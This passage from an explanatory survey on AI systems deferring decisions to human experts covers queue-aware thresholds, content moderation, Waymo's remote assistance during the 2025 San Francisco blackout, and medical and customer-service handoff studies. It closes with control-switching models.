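Saketos and colleagues proved that M never falls as the queue grows. An extra case makes the queue one case longer until the experts next run out of work, and that takes longer when more cases are already waiting.

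The formula for M is simple at the end of the day, when no more cases will arrive. Suppose the experts finish one review per round with probability μ, and each waiting case costs w per round. A review then takes 1/μ rounds on average. A case that joins b others waits (b + 1)/μ − 1 rounds after the one in which it arrives, so

M = R + w × ((b + 1)/μ − 1)

The table applies this formula to the costs in the researchers' main tests, rescaled so that an error costs 100. A review costs 25, each round of waiting costs 3, and μ is 35%.

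| Cases already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Marginal cost of deferral | Accept the model's answer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 30.6 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 56.3 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 90.6 | 9% |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore goes to an expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when three cases are waiting. The thresholds are usually even lower earlier in the day, because an extra case can also delay cases that haven't arrived yet.

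### Learning only from deferred cases

To use this threshold, the system needs an estimate of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. This estimate may have to come from *selective feedback*, in which the correct answer becomes known only for cases sent to the expert. The queue also delays that feedback.

Selective feedback can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at a certain confidence level, and the system defers cases when it estimates the model's accuracy to be below 70%. About one time in three, the model will get at least four of the first five reviewed cases right. A system that relies on the average so far would then estimate an accuracy of 80% or more and stop deferring those cases, so it would never get the reviews that could correct its estimate. An estimate that is too low does less lasting damage, because the system keeps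 deferring and collecting answers.

Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore starts by treating the model as always wrong, then uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviewed answers. In a run of 100,000 cases, it would put the accuracy of a confidence level with 4 right answers out of 5 at about 2%. With 80 out of 100, it would use 55%, and with 400 out of 500, it would use 70%. The algorithm still takes the backlog into account, so it doesn't send every uncertain case to a crowded queue.

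The researchers measured *regret*, which they defined as the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the model's accuracy at every confidence level from the start. They proved that, in the worst case, KL-PBD's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, and that no algorithm can do much better.

They tested it with small Qwen language models on maths problems and medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the regret for one of these models, Qwen3-4B, across 100,000 questions, where one wrong answer counts as 1.

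| Method | Medical questions | NuminaMath problems |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 |
| Less cautious version of KL-PBD | 40 | 108 |
| Uses the average accuracy so far | 2,237 | 1,057 |
| Treats the agreement score as the accuracy | 2,579 | 232 |
| Learns the accuracy but ignores the queue | 7,611 | 7,647 |

On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Agreement was a better guide on the maths problems, where trusting the score beat the standard version of KL-PBD. When the method relied on the average so far, the result depended on luck, and its regret with the smallest model on the maths problems ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs.

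Ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts answered each question before the next one arrived. It also did little harm on easy school maths, where the model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert. The experts in these tests were simulated and never wrong.

### Posts waiting for a moderator

Social media platforms face the same problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer.

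In their model, the system first makes a provisional decision to keep or remove a post. It then decides whether to put the post in the review queue and later chooses which post a moderator sees next. The provisional decision stands while the post waits, so a harmful post may keep doing harm and a harmless one may stay hidden.

Platforms commonly review posts whose estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that a type of post that looks harmless on average may include some very harmful posts, so it may need review more than a borderline type whose posts are all about equally harmful. Fixed thresholds also send moderators too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

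Their rule estimates the loss over a post's lifetime if no one reviews it. It sends the post for review if a weighted version of that loss is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. The queue length acts as a shadow price that updates with every post. In a simulation where the number of reviewers varied between nine and two, the rule's regret stayed close to zero. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the known staffing and arrival rates.

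Selective feedback also caused trouble in another simulation, where 95% of the posts of one type were harmful. The moderators always worked on another type, which had a longer queue. They never saw posts of the harmful type, so the system never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng add a priority queue with one place, reserved for a post whose type the system cannot yet classify reliably. Like Saketos and colleagues, they assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

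### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs the city's largest fleet of driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. This is an approval request, since the car already has a plan. The remote operator doesn't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

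Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the company reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

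But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said state law allows.

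Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more there. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, more than four for every stop.

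Even so, SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

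Outsiders can't easily tell how much each problem contributed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote staff help the cars.

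After the blackout, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond. Marking regions as blacked out, its main remedy, reduces the number of requests, and in the example of 1,000 taxis this would help more than doubling the staff.

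### Shared causes and unsafe stops

In that example, ten operators seem more than enough as long as the taxis ask for help independently. The hourly total would then almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, so the average number of requests on a normal day is a poor guide to how many operators the company needs. Saketos and colleagues' rule accounts for the backlog, but their model also assumes that queries are independent. Lykouris and Weng's model does allow the arrival rate to change.

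Both models also calculate a cost for each waiting case separately and add up the results. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others, as Smith noted, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. The cost of one more stopped car therefore depends on where it is and how many others have stopped.

When many cars need help for the same reason, one answer can also serve many of them. One notice that a region has no power can replace hundreds of separate confirmations, just as the phone call to the factory covered the 30 loan applicants who worked there.

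Waymo's protocol also relied on stopping as a safe default. Stopping keeps a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment, and one stationary car usually does little harm. But Smith distinguishes pausing in a traffic lane from reaching a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot continue its trip. He says that if a system pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't, it should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over when asked, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

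The blackout supports his distinction. The cars that delayed the ambulance and the fire crews had avoided one danger but created another for people outside them. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block the roads just as emergency crews most needed to get through.

### When the person is present but slow

In a car with level 3 (*conditional*) automation, the person who takes over is already in the driver's seat, so there is no queue. However, the driver may be looking at something else when the car signals them to take control.

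Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator, without time pressure, and recorded times from about 2 to 26 seconds.

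At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore give slower drivers too little warning. Even after taking the controls, a driver who has just looked up may not yet understand the traffic around the car.

### What to do when nobody answers

The deferral rule can include the risk of a late answer. Let a be the chance that the answer arrives in time, and F the expected loss from whatever the system does if it doesn't. Then:

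cost of deferring = a × (1 − h) × E + (1 − a) × F + R

Suppose an error adds a loss of 100, a review adds 5, the model is right 85% of the time and the expert 99%. Acting has an expected loss of 15. Deferring has an expected loss of 6 if the answer always arrives in time. If it arrives in time in only 80% of cases and the fallback adds a loss of 60, the expected loss from deferring is 17.8, so the model should act. If the fallback adds 10 instead, the expected loss from deferring is 7.8, and deferring is again the better choice.

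The simplest fallback is to keep waiting. This suits a loan application, where another hour makes little difference, but in other cases the harm from waiting can rise suddenly. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours during the city's Fourth of July gridlock in 2026. A car with an empty battery can't move even if an operator answers. San Francisco's mayor then called for statewide rules for robotaxis during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

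A car can also pull over and park somewhere safer. Waymo eventually told its fleet to do this during the blackout, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. The passenger still doesn't reach their destination, but a parked car is much less likely to block an ambulance. Each car needs a free space and a clear route to it, so the company has to start parking them before the streets fill up.

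Acting cautiously keeps traffic moving, and Waymo now relies on it more at dark signals. But the cautious rule, which is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, can be wrong. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where a car should follow their signals instead. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The article doesn't connect the recall with the changes made after the blackout, but a car that sends people fewer questions has to recognise more of these exceptions by itself.

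If a decision is easy to undo, the system can act at once and let a person correct it later. A platform can remove a suspicious post and restore it after review, though the post loses views in the meantime. A lender can reopen a refusal more easily than it can recover money it has lent, although by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. A car can't undo driving into a junction. When an action can't be undone, the system may still be able to gain time by taking a smaller step, as the Electric Elves assistants did when they postponed a meeting because a user hadn't replied.

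## What happened when real systems passed cases to people

In the lender example, the classifier and the officers together made fewer mistakes than either would have made alone. Researchers have looked for this complementarity in old medical records, randomised trials and large sets of test questions, and found it less often than one might expect from the theory.

### When a team can beat its better member

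Suppose a lender tests its model and an officer on the same 100 applications. Both are right about 80 and both are wrong about 4. Only the model is right about another 10, and only the officer is right about the remaining 6. The model scores 90% and the officer 86%. A perfect rejector would score 96%, 6 points better than the model.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define *opportunity* as the share of cases that only the person gets right, and *risk* as the share that only the model gets right. A rejector can be more accurate than the better of the person and the model by at most the smaller of these shares, which is 6% here.

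A real rejector achieves only part of the possible gain in accuracy. If it sends the officer 5 of the 6 applications that only she gets right, and 2 of the 10 that only the model gets right, the team scores 93%. If it sends her 3 of the 6 and 4 of the 10, the team scores 89%, which is worse than leaving everything to the model.

The team beats the model only if the officer is right more often than the model on the deferred cases where the two would disagree. It beats the officer only if the model is right more often than the officer on the cases the model keeps where they would disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no decisions, these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the team to beat both, provided it always accepts an answer they share, as a deferral system automatically does.

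Campagner and colleagues also examined seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision, so these were tests of advice, not deferral. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI. On spinal X-rays, clinicians alone were right 79% of the time, the AI 78%, and the final decisions 88%. On videos of possible intestinal bleeding, the figures were 73%, 83% and 78%, so the clinicians would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

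In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians corrected it often enough but rejected too many of its correct answers. They kept their own answer 85% to 91% of the time when only they were right, but switched to the AI's answer just 16% to 41% of the time when only the AI was right. The data fit this explanation better than the researchers' own, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

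Complementarity accounts for errors but not for the time that review takes. A system that is only as accurate as the officers may still be worth using if it takes half as long.

### CoDoC: replaying old scans

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested deferral on medical images from three countries. Their system, CoDoC, is a rejector for a diagnostic model that the hospital cannot retrain.

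The diagnostic model scores each image for how likely disease is. CoDoC learns from past cases that include this score, the clinicians' decision and the eventual diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right about patients with the disease and about patients without it. The designer sets how heavily to weigh a missed disease relative to a false alarm. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better under that weighting. Because cancers are rare, few past cases share any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

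CoDoC never processes the image itself, so it treats two scans with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one easy and the other hard.

The largest mammography test used records of 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had cancer. In the UK, two readers normally assess each scan, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this procedure with the AI alone and with CoDoC at two settings. At both settings, the scans CoDoC deferred went through the full procedure.

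| Who decides | Cancers caught | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduced false alarms, the team was at least as good as both the readers and the AI on both measures. It also needed 0.7 readings per scan instead of 2.1. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the figures in the table imply about 20%.

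The other setting would catch about one more cancer per 2,000 women, but raise about 20 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still count its specificity as no worse than the readers' because their test allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points.

CoDoC also helped at a US screening centre that had supplied none of the AI's training data, where the AI was less accurate. After the researchers tuned CoDoC on local cases, the AI and radiologists together caught 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists, with nearly the same rate of false alarms and less than half the readings. In the English data, CoDoC deferred more scans from women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, although it had no information about age.

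The tuberculosis test gave CoDoC little opportunity to improve on the AI alone. At three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, nearly 24,000 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for the disease. Clinics can use the X-ray to decide who needs the more expensive laboratory test. The researchers used CoDoC to combine radiologists with each of five commercial AI systems. For three of these, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone. For the two most accurate, it made no significant improvement.

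To test whether a better rejector could have done more with those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely improved on the AI, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped much. A rejector that also used the image might have found cases where the radiologists were better.

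All these results come from replaying old decisions. The radiologists had read every scan in the usual mix of cases, without knowing that an AI system might pass scans to them. With CoDoC in use, they would see fewer scans, and a larger share would be difficult. The galaxy and clinician experiments described earlier showed that both the mix of cases and being told that an AI has deferred can change people's answers. Replaying old decisions means assuming that neither has any effect.

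Old records can also mislabel cases. In another US dataset, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women whom the radiologist did not recall were unlikely to have a biopsy, so a cancer that the AI detected and the radiologist missed could be recorded as the AI's false alarm. That dataset's test portion also had only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer changed the detection rate by about 3 percentage points. The English records are better on both counts because they include 39 months of follow-up, which extends past each woman's next three-yearly screening.

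Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies must confirm the benefit. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the settings as "hypothetical".

### One radiologist or two: the Swedish mammography trial

A trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme changed how radiologists worked. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI.

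In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the reported 44% cut in reading workload.

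*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
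| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

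Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. AI support added 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women but removed only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers within the follow-up period. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* panel considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

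In this arrangement, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's score determined how much human attention each case received. This is not deferral in the strict sense, because the software never cleared a woman by itself. In CoDoC, the AI alone decides the cases it keeps, which saves more reading time but gives up the safeguard of having a radiologist read every case.

The trial also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the software's own judgment. It shows that radiologists with AI support did better than pairs of radiologists without it, but complementarity requires them to do better than the software alone as well. The results can't separate the effect of allocating readers by risk from the effect of helping them detect cancers, because the AI group received both.

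Studies without random assignment have also found improvements. When Denmark's national programme introduced AI-assisted reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that improvement.

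### Customer service at Alibaba

Unlike the Swedish software, which passed on untouched mammograms, an AI agent may hand over a conversation that has already gone wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such handoffs on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an agent and 345 to continue without one. The two groups handled 680,676 chats over the month, including two weeks before the agent started.

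The agent dealt only with standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats, and workers continued to handle the rest. It talked to the customer, worked out the problem and applied a scripted solution. Two monitoring programs handed the chat to the supervising worker if the request went beyond the agent's abilities or if the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also override the agent by stepping in on their own judgment.

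In the chats suitable for the agent, average length fell by 16.8%, but customers' ratings also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

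The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers with an agent switched to other customers less often during these chats, so the agent seems to have freed some of their attention. Across all chats, length fell by 3.2%, and ratings and repeat contacts did not change significantly.

The researchers then grouped the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that workers handled without an agent.

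| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff because the request was beyond the agent | 44% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Handoff because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +9.5% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

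The paper reports differences in logarithms as percentages, which distorts the larger effects. When the differences are converted correctly, technical handoffs took about 21% longer, handoffs of frustrated customers took about 50% longer, and chats that the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter.

Technical handoffs preserved quality but took extra time. Handoffs made after the customer had grown frustrated went worse on every measure. They also tended to come later in the chat, when the customer's mood had already soured.

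Workers put less effort into these late takeovers. They sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages after taking over from the agent, compared with 10.0 after a technical handoff. Based on the transcripts, a language model rated 44% of workers as proactive with frustrated customers and 58% as proactive after technical handoffs, but rated their empathy about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they could not save. Pay may also have contributed, since the paper describes a quality bonus for the workers' other chats but only payment by volume for those suitable for the agent.

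None of the comparisons between kinds of handoff was randomised. Alibaba randomly chose which workers got an agent, but whether a handoff took place depended on how the chat went. The researchers tried to correct for this by pairing chats with similar starting conditions, including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

The comparison still has an important bias. The frustrated group contains only chats that had already gone badly, while the matched chats only began the same way, and many of them will have gone well. Some customers would also have grown frustrated with a person. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm from late handoffs. It also doesn't show that earlier intervention would have saved the frustrated chats, although the better results when workers stepped in themselves make that plausible.

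The same bias should make the chats that the agent finished alone look better than average, because neither the monitoring programs nor the worker had detected a problem in them. Yet their ratings were 0.86 points lower than those of the matched chats. Because there were so many of them, they account for well over half of the total drop in ratings. Repeat contacts did not rise, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the agent communicated. A monitor that looks for unsolved problems and open frustration would miss customers who got an answer but disliked how they got it.

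### The search across many tasks

In 2026, two related projects tested whether people and language models complement each other across a wide range of questions, rather than on narrow tasks like reading mammograms or handling refund requests. The eventual aim was to use people to check AI systems.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and detecting deception. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 members of the public. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The best rejector, which compared the confidence of the two, raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about 4 questions in 952.

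People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rejector would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual rejectors left 93% to 99% of questions to the model and missed most of those that people would have got right. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The result does not rule out a small real gain, because the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting one of this size. The participants also had no special expertise, and some questions were at doctoral level. Deferring to specialists would probably have offered more room for improvement.

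To make complementarity more likely, Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They gathered 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, with questions such as whether a chatbot was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and groups of three people 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect rejector would therefore have scored 78.0%.

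The researchers evaluated 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each, they used the rejection rule that performed best on the test data, which biases the results upward. Even so, the teams scored an average of 0.3 points lower than their better member did alone. Some combinations helped, but no method helped consistently.

The obstacle was again recognising the right cases. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 73% of the time, and agreement among the three people was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. Better calibration did not help much, because confidence figures can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones.

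On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working unaided were right 36.7% of the time, while those who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. The study did not randomise this comparison, but the difference is consistent with automation bias. Showing people the system's best guess when it defers a case may therefore reduce the independent judgment that deferral is meant to provide.

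People were still more useful partners than a second model. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with those of Google's Gemini. A perfect rejector would have scored 78% to 79% when pairing a person with either model, but 75% when pairing the two models.

Models can choose well between themselves and a person when the person's advantage is visible. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model and a person share a small maze, each with a figure to move towards the same target. On each turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. Three of the four models gave the person the first move in 78% to 83% of games when the person's route was shorter, and nearly always moved their own figure otherwise. The fourth, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, did not distinguish between these cases.

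The models could work out whose route was shorter because they had the full map, but a model answering a factual question has no comparable map of what it and the person know. The maze is also weak evidence about ordinary users, since the only human players were four of the paper's authors. On the first move, no model gave the person a turn without recommending a direction, so even the selective models were directing the person more than deferring to them.

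## Switching control step by step

A lender's rejector can send one application to an officer without changing the next one. But in driving, whoever steers now determines where the car will be a second later. A driver who is already steering is also better prepared for the next bend than one who has just taken over.

### States, actions and two layers of choice

Researchers model such tasks as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the task is in a *state*, such as the car's lane and the traffic around it. The controller picks an *action*, such as steering left, that has a cost and affects the next state. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that matters for the future. The *value* of a state is the expected total cost from that state until the end of the task, so a lower value is better here.

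Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, split each step into two layers. In the upper layer, a switching policy picks the machine or the person, based on the current state and on who had control a moment ago. In the lower layer, the chosen controller picks the action, and the next state follows. The best switching policy has the lowest expected total of

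environment cost + control cost + switching cost

over all the steps. The environment cost covers harm such as hitting a stone. The control cost is the price of having a particular controller in charge for one step, much like a review cost. The switching cost applies only when control changes hands, because each handover takes mental effort.

### Why it can pay to hand over early

Suppose a car is driving itself towards a point where its lane closes. The penalty is 100 for a mistake, 2 for each step under the driver's control, and 3 for each switch. The table gives the chance of a mistake at each step.

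| Step | Machine | Driver who has just taken over | Driver already in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1% | 5% | – |
| Approach to the closure | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Merge | 30% | 40% | 5% |

The machine is least certain at the merge, but that is the worst place to hand over.

| When the driver takes over | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 + 2 + 30 = 33 |
| At the merge | 1 + 2 + (3 + 2 + 40) = 48 |
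| On the approach | 1 + (3 + 2 + 6) + (2 + 5) = 19 |
| On the open road | (3 + 2 + 5) + (2 + 2) + (2 + 5) = 21 |

A driver who takes over on the approach to a merge can get used to the controls while little can go wrong, and is ready by the time the car merges. The deferral rule for single cases would never hand over control, because at every step the machine would perform better than a driver who has just taken over. That rule leaves out the benefit of already having the driver in control at the next step.

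*Dynamic programming* finds the best plan by working backwards. At the merge, the expected cost is 7 if the driver already has control and 30 if the machine does. On the approach, leaving the machine in control costs 2 now and 30 later, a total of 32. Handing over costs 11 now and 7 later, a total of 18, so it is better. On the open road, leaving the machine in control costs 1 now and 18 later, a total of 19, which is better than the 21 for handing over at once.

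### Learning when to switch

The example assumes that all the probabilities are known. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2-MC, learns them over many drives. It counts how often each controller picked each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state. It then estimates the probabilities from these counts and builds *confidence sets* around the estimates. These sets contain all the probabilities that are plausible given the counts. With four times as many observations, they are roughly half as wide.

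Before each drive, the algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the switching policy that would perform best if the most favourable probabilities in both sets were true. If a person has rarely driven in heavy traffic, the counts are still consistent with excellent driving there, so the algorithm tends to give them control and learns how well they drive. On a real road, this approach could put an untested controller in charge at a dangerous moment.

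The researchers proved that, with high probability, the regret after T steps is at most roughly proportional to

L × S × √(A × T)

where L is the number of steps in a drive, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Four times as many steps only double this limit, so the average extra cost per step falls towards zero.

For a single driver, the guarantee is slightly weaker than that of UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns directly how the next state depends on who has control. Separating people from the environment helps when there are several drivers, because what the algorithm learns about the road applies to all of them. With ten drivers, the main part of the limit is about 3 times as large as with one, compared with 10 times for UCRL2.

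The experiments simulated ten-step drives on a three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained only on roads without cars. The simulated person estimated the penalty for each lane with random errors, but did better than the machine in heavy traffic. UCRL2-MC learned to leave quiet roads to the machine and give the person control as traffic increased. It switched to the person more often when there was no penalty for switching or for human control. Over 20,000 drives with one person, it did about as well as UCRL2. With ten people of differing skill, its regret was clearly lower than UCRL2's.

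### Training the machine for its part of the drive

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues used a machine already trained to drive by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained the machine and the switching policy together. A lender whose officer already knows shops might train a small model on farms for the same reason. Reinforcement learning is learning from the penalties and rewards of actions, and "triage" is their term for dividing decisions between machine and person.

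The first stage of the method uses recordings of the person driving alone, so the untrained machine endangers nobody. From these, the method estimates how well the team's choices would have worked out, giving more weight to steps where the team would probably have done what the person did. In the second stage, training continues with the machine and the person driving together. This is necessary because recordings of someone driving alone can't show how they drive just after taking over. The machine now learns only from the steps it controls, so it specialises in those situations.

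The researchers tested this on a similar simulated road, with drives of 20 steps and three kinds of team:

- The person overlooked cars and the machine could not detect grass. Together they had lower costs than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time.
- The machine could detect everything, but each step under its control cost 1, to represent a person who wants to stay in charge. Its share fell to about 25%, and it took over only to avoid danger.
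- The machine could not detect stones. The person always overlooked grass, and also overlooked cars at the moment of taking over.

They compared their method with one that learned when to switch but could not change how the machine drove. In the third test, that method gave the person control to avoid a stone, and the person steered dangerously close to a car they had overlooked. The full method kept the machine in control at that point and performed better overall. In the first two tests, the methods did about equally well, so adapting the machine helped only when switching changed the person's behaviour. The simulated people had simple, fixed blind spots, which are easier to learn than a real driver's lapses.

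### Asking, waiting and taking control back

In these simulations, the person always takes over when the switching policy selects them. The Electric Elves assistants couldn't rely on this because their users were often away from their desks. An early version learned when to ask the user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer. After the developers added a five-minute limit, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

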